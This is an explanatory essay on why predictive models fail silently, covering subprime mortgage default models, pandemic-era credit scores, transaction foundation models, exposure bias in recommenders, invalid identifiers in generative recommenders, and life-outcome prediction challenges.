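A bank that keeps a mortgage on its books loses money if the borrower defaults. Its loan officers therefore have a reason to find out things that no form records, such as whether the borrower's job is secure or whether the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Economists call this soft information, as opposed to hard information, such as a credit score, which a third party can verify. Under securitisation, the lender sells its loans to investors, who see only the hard information and base their price on it. Collecting soft information then costs the lender money without raising the price it gets for the loan.

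Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that this change in incentives undermined default models for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Lenders securitised about 35% of these loans in 1997–2000 and about 70% from 2001 on. Meanwhile, interest rates came to depend much more on hard information. The borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan's size relative to the house's value) explained 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006.

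To test the effect on predictions, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans from 1997–2000. It uses the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan and amount of paperwork behind it to predict default within two years. They applied it to loans from 2001–2006 with the weights unchanged. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors reported in the paper.

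| Year of loan | Average credit score | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 624 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 637 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 639 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 636 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

The model predicted that the loans of 2006 would be safer than those of 2001, mainly because credit scores had improved, but they defaulted twice as often. Its predictions became more reassuring as the loans got riskier, which is worse than giving no warning. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, for whom soft information matters most. Among the loans of 2006, the error was about a third smaller for borrowers whose scores were 70 points higher.

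When the model was refitted every year on all earlier loans, its average error for 2006 was still 15.1 percentage points, compared with 25.5 for the frozen model. Even this test favored the refitted model, because it used data on which 2005 loans defaulted within two years, and nobody could have known that until 2007.

### Which cause was at work?

Rajan and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence for their explanation. A model fitted to the earliest loans with little paperwork had an average error of only about one point on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain its later failure. By 2006, the error was 20.1 points for loans with little paperwork and 9.8 points for fully documented ones, although lenders made both kinds in largely the same areas. In 2001 and 2002, there had been no clear difference between the two.

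The third piece of evidence concerns house prices, the obvious rival explanation. The model also underpredicted defaults on loans made in 2001–2004, even though national house prices did not fall in the two years after those loans. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in house prices over the following two years, which no lender could have known in advance. The error for 2006, the worst year, fell from 15.1 to 6.1 points. So house prices seem to account for more than half, but not all, of the error that remained that year after yearly refitting.

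In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) doubt that securitisation is the main explanation. The kind that Rajan and colleagues studied nearly disappeared around 2008, so if it were, models trained on later loans should have become stable. They took millions of US mortgages of all kinds from 2004–2016, trained a model on each year's loans, and tested it on every other year's. A logistic regression trained on 2006 loans underpredicted defaults among loans made only a year later, by 37% for house purchases and by more than 52% for refinancing.

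After 2008, the models were still wrong, but they mostly overpredicted defaults instead. A model trained on purchase loans from 2009 overpredicted defaults among purchase loans from 2015 by 42%, even though the researchers had given it the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment rates. Random forests can fit much more complicated relationships than logistic regression, but their predictions were usually less accurate. Predictions were better when conditions stayed similar. A model trained on purchase loans from 2012 was within about 20% of the actual number of defaults in each of the next four years.

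Kiefer and Mayock also measured how strongly a missing deposit predicted default. In 2007, borrowers with no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who borrowed less than 60% of the house's value. For purchase loans in 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. The overall default rate on purchase loans fell by a factor of about 6.5 between those years, which leaves much of this twentyfold drop unexplained. The base-rate correction would not have been enough, because the relation between deposits and default had also changed (concept shift).

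The two papers conflict less than their authors suggest. Default models can evidently fail without a securitisation boom, but the comparison of paperwork is still good evidence that securitisation made the failure worse in the early 2000s. In the journal version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe the incentive more precisely, saying that lenders gained by making loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even if they looked bad on unreported ones.

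### Applicants to whom nobody lent

If the argument about soft information is right, the model failed because its training data left out some applicants with acceptable scores. Loan officers in the 1990s had turned them away because something else worried them. The model's risk estimate for a score of 600 therefore came from people whom a loan officer had also approved, but lenders later applied it to people nobody had looked at closely.

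Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they refuse. Reject inference is the practice of estimating how those applicants would have repaid. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan, the lender approves 600, and 30 of those default. The default rate among all applicants would be 3% if none of the other 400 would have defaulted, and 43% if all of them would have defaulted. The lender's records are consistent with any rate in that range.

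The lender can narrow the range only by making an assumption about the refused applicants. It can assume that they behave like approved applicants with the same inputs, but this fails if loan officers used soft information. It can instead guess that they default twice as often as approved applicants, which gives an overall default rate of 7%, or four times as often, which gives 11%. The choice is hard to check because the usual test data also consist of approved applicants, so a bad guess may not lower the model's test results.

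Lenders can pay for better data on the applicants they refuse. A credit bureau may have records of how these applicants repaid other lenders, but not for those whom every lender refused. A lender can also approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and accept the losses.

Some applicants are hard to score because their credit files contain few past loans or payments. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) finds that widely used US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups. It attributes this mainly to the limited information in these people's files rather than to a badly fitted scoring model. It estimates that making scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the disparities in mortgage approval rates.

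A model's scores can be noisy for people with thin credit files and still be calibrated. But a loan officer sees the same 10% risk of default whether it is based on twenty years of payments or one phone contract. A few bank statements would be much more likely to change the second estimate, and the score doesn't show this. An applicant who is refused also misses out on a loan that would have added to their file.

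### Credit scores during the pandemic

US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020. Job losses normally lead to missed payments, but delinquencies on mortgages and car loans fell, as the Federal Reserve (2021) documented in a note on household debt. The government sent people money, and many borrowers got permission to suspend payments for a time (forbearance). A model that had learned the usual link between unemployment and default would have predicted far too many defaults.

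Credit scores erred in the opposite direction. Surane explains in *Fed: Almighty credit score isn’t as reliable POST-COVID* that credit reports treated borrowers in forbearance as if they were still paying. The scores of homeowners who used mortgage forbearance rose by an average of 14 points, compared with 7 points for those who didn't. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reports that about 8% of borrowers in mortgage forbearance were already behind when it began, and lenders then reported the vast majority of them as current. Joelle Scally, an analyst at the New York Fed, warned that scores "may be less informative" as a result.

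The whole distribution of scores shifted. The share of borrowers with subprime scores had been falling for years, and in another note the Federal Reserve (2021) found that it fell faster after March 2020, largely because of the forbearance rules. The Philadelphia Fed (2024) found that people with lower scores gained more points than others.

The best available measure of the resulting error comes from loans taken out in mid-2021. Borrowers later failed to repay credit cards and personal loans from that time about as often as would be expected of people with scores 25 points lower, according to *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble* (Fox Business, citing the Wall Street Journal). For car loans, the difference was 10 points. *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* (Sánchez and Mori, 2023) also links the later rise in missed card payments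 to people whose scores had recently improved.

Higher prices and interest rates might also explain some of the 25 points, because they strained household budgets after the loans began. Lower lending standards cannot explain the gap, since the comparison already takes the borrower's score into account. The Boston Fed's *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* found that cards opened in 2021 and 2022 went to people with lower scores than cards opened shortly before the pandemic did. Lenders who lowered their standards this way could see that they were taking on more risk.

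Headline figures about subprime borrowers are harder to interpret because borrowers move between score bands, which can by itself raise a band's delinquency rate. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) examines this movement and reports that the delinquency rate on subprime car loans in the third quarter of 2023 was the highest since 2000. Suppose that 20 of 100 subprime borrowers have a 10% risk of default and the other 80 have a 20% risk, for an average of 18%. If forbearance lifts the 20 safer borrowers into the next band up, where 80 borrowers have a 2% risk, the subprime average rises to 20% and the higher band's average rises from 2% to 3.6%, although nobody's risk has changed.

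The problem lasted longer for student loans. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, compared borrowers whose federal loans had automatic forbearance with 10 million others whose private or bank-owned loans did not. The second group struggled with their payments, which suggested that the first group would too once relief ended. For almost five years, a paused loan looked the same in a credit file whether or not the borrower could have afforded the payments. Payments resumed in October 2023, but missed payments only began to reappear in credit files in early 2025. A person's score could then drop suddenly, even if their financial trouble had begun long before.

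These inflated scores were silent failures, but they do not fit the fourth criterion for confabulation very well, because the scoring models did not have to fill a gap in the file. They used an entry, "current", that no longer meant what it had meant in the training data, which is closer to repeating misinformation.

### Keeping the order but losing the level

A credit score ranks borrowers by risk rather than giving a probability of default, and each lender works out from past loans what default rate goes with a score of, say, 680. Banking Exchange's *Increased credit card delinquency rates caused by lenders taking more risk*, which summarises a CFPB analysis, reports that scores rose by about 10 points on average during the pandemic. Lenders who did not adjust for this may not have realised how much risk they were taking. The CFPB's own post, *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in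 2019 because lenders took on more risk*, shows that card loans from 2021, 2022 and 2023 went delinquent faster.

If every score rises by 10 points, the order of borrowers and the AUC stay the same, but a lender that still approves everyone above 680 now accepts people who would have scored 671 before.

In reality, the ranking of borrowers must have changed a little too. Homeowners in forbearance gained 7 points more than other homeowners, so some who had needed help overtook some who had not. Seven points is a small difference on a scale from 300 to 850, so this is probably a smaller problem than the change in the overall level of scores.

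The mortgage model seems to have lost more of its ranking power. Rajan and colleagues tested how well its predictions explained actual defaults. Their measure of fit was 7% for the original model on its training loans, but only 3% for loans from 2001 and 1% for loans from 2006. The test refits the overall level of the predictions, so predictions that were too low by the same amount throughout would not have caused this decline. Kiefer and Mayock do not measure ranking.

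### Models trained on raw transactions

A credit score summarises a person's past borrowing. Several financial companies besides Mastercard now train large neural networks on individual payments instead. These transaction foundation models could in principle detect that someone's wages have stopped, long before a missed payment appears in the credit file.

*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the digital bank Revolut. The researchers trained it to fill in hidden parts of customer records, using 24 billion events, including payments, trades and app use, from 26 million customers in 111 countries. They then adapted it to narrow tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will default within 12 months, so its final output is still an ordinary score.

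On credit scoring, the largest version of PRAGMA improved on Revolut's existing model by 12.4% in AUC and by 130.2% in PR-AUC, a measure that puts more weight on picking out rare defaulters. These figures are relative because Revolut considers the absolute ones commercially sensitive. An increase of 130% could mean a rise from 0.10 to 0.23 or from 0.30 to 0.69, and a model scoring 0.23 would be much less reliable than one scoring 0.69. Extra size didn't help with every task. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on a rival approach to forecasting transactions, notes that PRAGMA's gain in spotting recurring payments was nearly the same for versions a hundred times apart in size.

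PRAGMA failed at detecting money laundering, where its main evaluation score was 47.1% lower than the existing system's. Ostroukhov and colleagues explain that the model processes each customer's history separately, while the evidence of laundering often lies in connections between customers. It still returns a score for every account, and that score doesn't show when the relevant evidence is in another customer's records.

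Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, has published more about how its model behaves over time. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, which combines a transaction network with 291 conventional inputs, some of them credit bureau scores. The model predicts whether a customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later. Its AUC was 1.25% higher than the previous model's, about three times the gain from a typical upgrade at the bank. Nubank now uses it for credit decisions about more than 100 million people.

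In a smaller experiment, the transaction network alone did worse than the conventional inputs alone, and combining them did better than either. Because nuFormer relies on both, it also inherits any errors in the bureau scores.

Braithwaite and colleagues tested nuFormer on six months of data from after its training period, and its lead over the old model stayed steady. That supports choosing nuFormer over the old model, but it is weaker evidence that either model stayed accurate, because the lead would also stay steady if both got worse at the same rate. Neither Nubank nor Revolut reports calibration. Revolut does not report a test on a later period either, although it did check that PRAGMA still works when a customer's latest events arrive late. Flinter gives no figures for Mastercard's model, saying only that it outperformed standard techniques in testing and was better at recognising legitimate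 purchases of wedding rings.

The training period may matter as much as the model's architecture. Ostroukhov and colleagues used 25 months of data from 2023 to 2025, partly for the sensible reason that older records reflect products and habits that no longer exist. But that period contains no shock like those of 2008 or 2020. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on loans from a mix of economic conditions made logistic regression more stable but did little for random forests. Nobody has published a comparable test for transaction models.

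Nubank compares past records with their current versions to find errors in its data. It found that early repayments of "buy now, pay later" purchases had altered the dates of transactions. This leaked information from the future into the past, which would have made the model look better in tests than in use. The bank also monitors every input for changes in its distribution, along with totals such as daily transactions and spending. Monitoring of this kind would surely have raised an alarm in the spring of 2020, but the bank could not have learned from it that defaults were about to fall.

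## Recommenders compared with randomised exposure

A film service knows within seconds whether a viewer pressed play, while a lender waits a year or two to learn whether a borrower defaulted. This faster feedback should make a recommender's mistakes easier to catch, but it covers only the films the viewer was shown. If the service shows ten films and the catalogue contains another that the viewer would have enjoyed much more, neither the service nor the viewer knows.

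Researchers call the resulting distortion exposure bias. It is a case of selective labels in which users, unlike refused borrowers, don't know what was withheld from them. Developers usually train a recommender on part of its click log and test it on the rest, so the test data have the same gap as the training data. Measuring the error requires showing people items that the recommender would not have picked.

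### Four films and two models

Suppose a service with four films shows one film to each of 1,000 viewers. It picks the film at random but heavily favours film A. Two new models then predict what share of viewers will play each film.

| Film | Viewers shown it | Plays | Actual share | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 210 | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| B | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 14% |
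| C | 50 | 20 | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| D | 50 | 5 | 10% | 20% | 6% |

Model 1 is exactly right about A and B but ranks C, the film with the most appeal, last. Model 2's figures are all a little too low, but its ranking is correct. A developer compares the models by averaging the gap between the predicted and actual share over all 1,000 log entries. The average gap is 2.0 percentage points for Model 1 and 5.8 for Model 2. Model 1 looks almost three times as accurate because 900 of the entries are for the two films it gets right.

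Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by giving more weight to entries that were unlikely to get into the log. The propensity is the probability that the log contains a given pair of user and item. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, give the estimate of the average error for $U$ users and $I$ items as

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{U \cdot I} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}} ,$$

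where $\delta_{u,i}$ is the error for user $u$ and item $i$, and $P_{u,i}$ is the propensity. An entry for film A now counts $1/0.70$ or about 1.4 times, and an entry for C or D counts 20 times. For the two models, this gives

$$\hat{R}_1 = \frac{50 \times 30/0.05 + 50 \times 10/0.05}{1000 \times 4} = 10 ,$$

$$\hat{R}_2 = \frac{700 \times 6/0.70 + 200 \times 6/0.20 + 50 \times 4/0.05 + 50 \times 4/0.05}{1000 \times 4} = 5 .$$

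These are the errors the developer would have found if every viewer had seen every film, and Model 2 is now clearly better. The method works because a pair with a 5% chance of appearing in the log counts 20 times when it appears, so on average it counts once.

The weighting works only if every pair has some chance of appearing. A service that always shows its ten top-ranked films gives all the others a propensity of zero, and weighting can't replace the missing data. Very small propensities are also a problem. If the service had shown C to only one viewer in 1,000, that person's reaction would have represented everyone's.

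### Random songs and random coats

In 2006, users of Yahoo!'s LaunchCast radio service rated ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) compared these ratings with those the same people had given in normal use. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. Using data from 400 of the participants, the researchers estimated that the service had a rating on file for 22.5% of the songs a user would give five stars, but only 1.4% of those they would give one star. Users cause part of this selection, since they can steer their station towards music they like.

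A standard model trained on the ordinary ratings was off by 1.21 stars on the random songs, and a model that allowed for the unequal chances was off by 0.71. Making the standard model more complex improved its fit to the ordinary ratings but slightly worsened its predictions for random songs. A developer without the random ratings could easily have mistaken this for progress. The better model also depended on random data, because its estimates of the unequal chances, or propensities, came from the 400 participants. When the model had to learn the propensities, starting from those estimates, its error stayed well above 0.71.

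Schnabel and colleagues show how badly an uncorrected test can go wrong. They filled in a table of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films so that they knew every rating, then revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to appear. They tested several sets of predictions. One was perfect except that it gave five stars to some films that deserved one. Another made the much milder mistake of giving five stars to the same number of films that deserved four.

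| Predictions | True average error | Error on the revealed ratings | Error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some one-star films get five stars | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Some four-star films get five stars | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

One set of predictions is about four times worse than the other, but the uncorrected test scores it as about 16 times better. The log contains few one-star ratings, so mistakes about films that people dislike barely affect the score.

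The weighted figures are so accurate because Schnabel and colleagues set the propensities themselves. On real data they had to estimate the propensities, and the benefit of weighting varied. With the Yahoo! ratings, weighting during training cut the mean squared error on random songs from 1.89 to 0.99. They also collected a smaller dataset, Coat, in which 290 people each rated 24 coats of their own choice and 16 random ones. The error on Coat fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

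### Data on every video

Ten random songs per person is still a small sample. *KuaiRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a much fuller one from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Over 15 days, the company inserted unseen videos into the feeds of 1,411 users until they had seen nearly all of 3,327 videos. The resulting table is 99.6% complete, and the missing 0.4% comes from users who had blocked certain creators.

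Researchers who have a full table can hide parts of it and see how their conclusions change. Gao and colleagues did this with eight methods that suggest videos to simulated users over several rounds. Some of the methods also ask users about their tastes. One method, which always suggests the videos that most people like, did well when the test data consisted mainly of well-liked videos and got worse as the researchers added the rest. In the more realistic setting, where users could be happy with more than one video, the ranking of the eight methods changed even when the hidden parts were chosen at random. Sparse data can therefore mislead even when it is unbiased, though bias made the changes larger.

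Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, used the same table to check the usual way of comparing recommenders. They ranked 123 model configurations by an ordinary test on logged data and again by the nearly complete table. Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 when two rankings have the same order to −1 when one reverses the other, ranged from −0.17 to −0.59, depending on the details of the test. A developer who relied on the logged data would have tended to pick the worse models. The model that did best at finding videos people watched at least twice through never ranked higher than 27th in an ordinary test.

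Exposure bias is probably only part of the explanation. Parajuli and colleagues note that they had to split the data at random rather than by time, and that treating watch time as a rating may have disadvantaged some models. On MovieLens, a film dataset for which 51 users had judged extra films, the agreement was positive but weak, with a tau of 0.43 at best. Logged tests therefore range from somewhat informative to worse than useless, and one can't tell from the log alone which applies.

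### One random video at a time

Few users would put up with 15 days of that. In a later experiment, Kuaishou instead occasionally replaced a video in the feed with a random one, without telling users. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,186,059 such insertions over about two weeks, involving 27,285 users and 7,583 videos.

*When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measure of the gap by comparing normal recommendations with random insertions for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 33.6% of a video when the recommender chose it and 13.3% when it was inserted at random. An analyst who used the recommendation log to predict how much of a video a random user would watch would overestimate it by a factor of 2.5.

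Almost three quarters of this gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared each video with itself across the two sets of data. That is what one would expect if the recommender is doing its job of showing videos to people who like them, but it isn't proof, because the circumstances of each viewing also differed. The log was much more reliable for ranking types of content than for measuring their appeal. The order of the 38 categories was similar in both sets of data, with a correlation of 0.78, and seven of the top ten were the same.

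A modest amount of random data can also correct the figures. Zhang and colleagues calculated a correction for each category from the first nine days and applied it to the next eight. The average error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for a single correction across all categories.

Random videos evidently bore people, so a company has a reason to show as few as it can. *ACT* (2025) describes a production system that shows two random candidates in prominent positions, but only for a small fraction of requests. The candidates come from a pool the system has already selected, so even this test can't detect a good item that never reached the pool.

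### Feedback loops

Suppose the film service adopts Model 1 and then shows only the model's top three films, A, B and D. The log gains no new data on film C for training the next model, so the old underestimate of 10% stands unless someone deliberately tests it.

Chaney and colleagues (2017) simulated such loops in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for such simulations, explains the set-up. Each simulated user has a true utility for every item but knows it only imperfectly. The user picks one item from a list and tends to favour those near the top. In some runs the recommender trains once, and in others it keeps retraining on the choices it has influenced. Chaney and colleagues found that the loop made users' behaviour more alike than ideal recommendations would have, without a matching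 gain in utility.

The simulation has an advantage over any real log because the programmers set every user's preferences, so they know what each user would have preferred. The results show that a feedback loop is enough to make users' choices more alike under these assumptions. They cannot show how strong the effect is on a real service, where users may search for things themselves, follow a friend's advice, or get bored and leave.

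Companies do run into the problem, however. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says that a model trained only on videos chosen by the previous recommender cannot get past that system's limits. Kuaishou therefore lets the new model propose other videos and rewards it according to how much a second model predicts users will like them. The second model also learned from user behaviour on the app, so this reduces the new model's dependence on earlier recommendations but doesn't eliminate it.

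### Click probabilities in advertising

Advertising is the branch of recommendation where a wrong probability gets noticed quickly. Advertisers often pay only when someone clicks, so in a simple auction the ad platform multiplies each bid by the predicted click probability and shows the ad with the highest product. The size of the difference between two probabilities therefore helps decide which ad wins, whereas a film service that only sorts its list needs just their order.

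Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click and another bids $1. The model predicts that 3% of viewers will click on the first ad and 5% on the second. The first ad wins because it should bring in 6 cents per display, compared with 5 cents for the second. If the first ad's true click rate is 2%, it brings in only 4 cents. Over a million displays, the platform earns $10,000 less than if it had shown the second ad.

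The platform can detect the error after 10,000 displays, when it expects 300 clicks and has about 200, a shortfall of nearly six standard errors. A mortgage lender with an equally wrong score would need years to gather such evidence. Calibration fails here as elsewhere, but outcomes arrive within minutes and in large numbers, and someone loses money when they differ from the forecast.

Even so, comparing predicted with actual clicks catches only overestimates. An ad whose appeal the model overestimates wins auctions and then gets fewer clicks than predicted. But if the model predicts a 1% click rate for an ad whose true rate is 5%, the ad loses its auctions, so nobody sees it and there are no clicks to reveal the mistake. The comparison will miss this error unless the platform sometimes shows ads that lost.

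### Recommenders that write item identifiers

The recommenders discussed so far score items from a list, so they cannot recommend a film that isn't on it. Generative recommenders work more like chatbots. They generate the next item's identifier one token at a time, so the identifier may not match any real item.

*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023) introduced TIGER, whose design many later systems follow. TIGER gives each product a semantic ID, a short series of numbers that describes the product. A text encoder first turns the title, price, brand and category into a list of coordinates. The system compares these with 256 reference points and records the number of the nearest one. It subtracts that point's coordinates and repeats the process on the remainder with a second set of 256 points, then does the same with a third. The first number captures the broad type of product,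 such as hair care, and the later ones add detail. A fourth number separates products that share the first three, so an ID might be (7, 1, 4, 0).

Four numbers with 256 possible values each allow about 4.3 billion combinations. (The paper mistakenly gives 4 trillion.) The paper's Beauty dataset has 12,101 products, so only about one combination in 355,000 is used. Suppose the catalogue contains products with the IDs (7, 1, 4, 0) and (7, 2, 9, 0). A model that writes 7, then 1, then 9 has chosen a plausible number each time, but no product's ID starts with that sequence. Language models can make up a citation in much the same way, by joining a real author to a likely title.

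An invented product ID is much less dangerous than an invented citation, because the system has to look the ID up in a table to display the product, and the lookup fails. The customer never sees the invented ID and the operator can count every case, so the failure isn't silent.

### How often it happens

Between 0.1% and 1.6% of the identifiers in TIGER's top ten suggestions were invalid, depending on the dataset. Later systems often do better. *Closing the Performance Gap in Generative Recommenders* (2025) found that its model, MARIUS, produced invalid identifiers even less often than TIGER, and concluded that forcing the model to output only valid ones is unnecessary in practice. *Unleashing the Native Recommendation Potential* (2026) replaced numeric identifiers with descriptive terms and reports that over 99% of those in its top ten were valid. In *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs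 in Generative Recommendation* (2026), the figure was 99% or 100% for each of three product datasets. *One Model, Two Markets* (2026), which covers recommendations mixed with advertisements, found no invalid ad identifiers on four datasets.

All of these tests used research datasets, most of them small. OneRec, which by 2025 handled about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's main app, did much worse. After its developers added reinforcement learning, more than half of the identifiers it generated matched no video.

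The report's explanation is that this training lowers the probability of videos that users are predicted to dislike. That probability shifts to whichever output is currently most probable, leaving some valid tokens about as unlikely as invalid ones. The developers then added a reward for valid identifiers. When they applied it only to the five most probable of 128 candidates, validity among those five soon reached 100%, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When they applied it to five random candidates instead, overall validity rose to 95%.

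These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because TIGER's covers the ten best suggestions and OneRec's covers all 128 candidates. But a drop below 50% is large enough to show that further training can undo a generative recommender's low invalid rate.

### Valid identifiers and good choices

Rewards make invalid identifiers rarer but cannot rule them out, as *ZeroGR* (2026) points out. They are simple to remove afterwards, but until then they take up places that real items could have had. Constrained decoding prevents them from appearing. The system stores all permitted identifiers in a prefix tree, which lists the numbers that may follow each partial identifier. In the example, the tree allows only 4 after (7, 1), so the system sets the probability of every other number to zero.

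Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, made this fast enough for YouTube, where in one application the tree holds 20 million recently uploaded videos. The check adds 0.033 milliseconds per step. It also keeps the model from recommending items that exist but are out of stock, out of date or legally restricted, an error that validity rates don't measure.

The tree cannot ensure a good choice. *SIDScope* (2026) ran the same trained recommender with and without constraints on 500 test cases, generating 50 candidates for each. The constraints reduced the number of invalid candidates from 988 out of 25,000 to zero. They also raised the number of cases in which the 50 candidates included the item the user went on to choose, from 35 to 39. But the share of those items found in the top 20 was 4.2% both times.

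Exposure bias also affects the figure of 4.2%, which looks very low. Some users might have been just as happy with one of the other suggestions, but the data don't record that. However, a real mistake early in the identifier is hard to recover from. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) notes that with a prefix tree, accuracy depends heavily on the first few tokens. If the first number stands for make-up and the customer wants shampoo, the system will still recommend make-up, because the tree only ensures that the product exists.

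Training can also make a recommender repetitive even when every product it names is real. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) rewarded a generative model for suggestions that scored well with a conventional recommender that learns from the choices of similar users. On a dataset of beauty products, the trained model ranked 837 different products first across all users. A model trained with random rewards ranked 1,313 first and was about as accurate, with the right product in its top ten 8.5% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the first model. On sports products, the number fell to 169, compared with 840 under random rewards, and accuracy fell as well.

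## Behavioural predictions checked against later outcomes

A film recommender gets reactions only to the films it showed. Births, dropouts and burglaries happen whether or not a model predicted them, so researchers can in principle check every prediction, including those that said the event would not happen. But somebody has to keep the predictions, wait for the outcomes and compare the two.

### Six outcomes and 160 teams

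Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report on the Fragile Families Challenge, which drew on a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. The task was to predict six things at age 15: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams saw these outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers used the other half for scoring. The score was

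$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2} ,$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome for family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that gives every family the average scores 0.

The best of 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The baseline was a regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome itself or something close to it at age nine. It did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many teams.

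The teams used very different methods, but even the two sets of predictions that differed most were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Disagreement between retrained models was a good warning of error on the income data that Cooper and colleagues studied. Here, disagreement would probably have missed most of the errors, because the models were wrong in the same way.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same study and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A regression on a single variable did nearly as well, with a median difference of 0.01.

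A few outcomes were much easier to predict. The chosen models reached 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. The single-variable regression did equally well on income, and for height, the child's sex and height percentile at age nine were enough. So models can predict some things about people six years ahead, though they seldom need to be complicated. All the families belonged to one cohort, which made the test easier than real use, where a model has to predict for people born later.

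A low $R^2$ doesn't by itself make a model misleading. If six of 100 families will be evicted, a model that gives every family a 6% risk has an $R^2$ of zero, but an agency that knows this won't use the score to tell families apart. The model's failure to distinguish between families becomes silent only when a screen replaces the 6% with "not at risk".

### Chance or a bad model

*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data in a Data Challenge* (2024), the design paper for a later competition, lists three explanations that researchers proposed for the poor predictions: scientists don't understand child development well enough, the outcomes are inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families are too few for machine learning. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues went back to 40 of the families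 and asked them about their lives. The preprint, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), reports 114 interviews with 73 people and divides the sources of failure into irreducible error and learning error.

The distinction is easiest to see with a yes/no outcome. Take people with identical inputs, of whom a share $q$ will have the outcome, and a model that gives them all the probability $p$. The expected squared error is

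$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2 .$$

The first term is irreducible error, which no model with the same inputs can remove. The second is learning error, which is zero if the model gives the right probability. If $q$ is 20%, a model that returns 20% has an expected squared error of 0.16. A model that returns 5% understates the risk fourfold, which is a silent failure, but its error is 0.1825, only 14% higher. A measure of overall accuracy can therefore make a model that gives the right probability look bad and barely penalise one that is seriously wrong.

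Whether prediction error counts as "irreducible" also depends on what data were recorded. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–2023. One version of the task used a survey, with 987 people for training and 395 for testing. The other used government registers, with 4 million people for training and 1 million for testing.

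The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

| Data | Precision | Recall | F1 of best model | F1 of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 91% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.64 (stated intentions only) |
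| Registers | 55% | 64% | 0.59 | 0.19 (age, partner and similar facts) |

Births were more common in the survey's sample, which explains part of its lead, but the survey model still scored 0.63 after adjusting for this. More data didn't close the gap, because the register model barely improved beyond about 100,000 people. The survey's advantage was that it asked people whether and when they wanted children, which millions of register records couldn't show.

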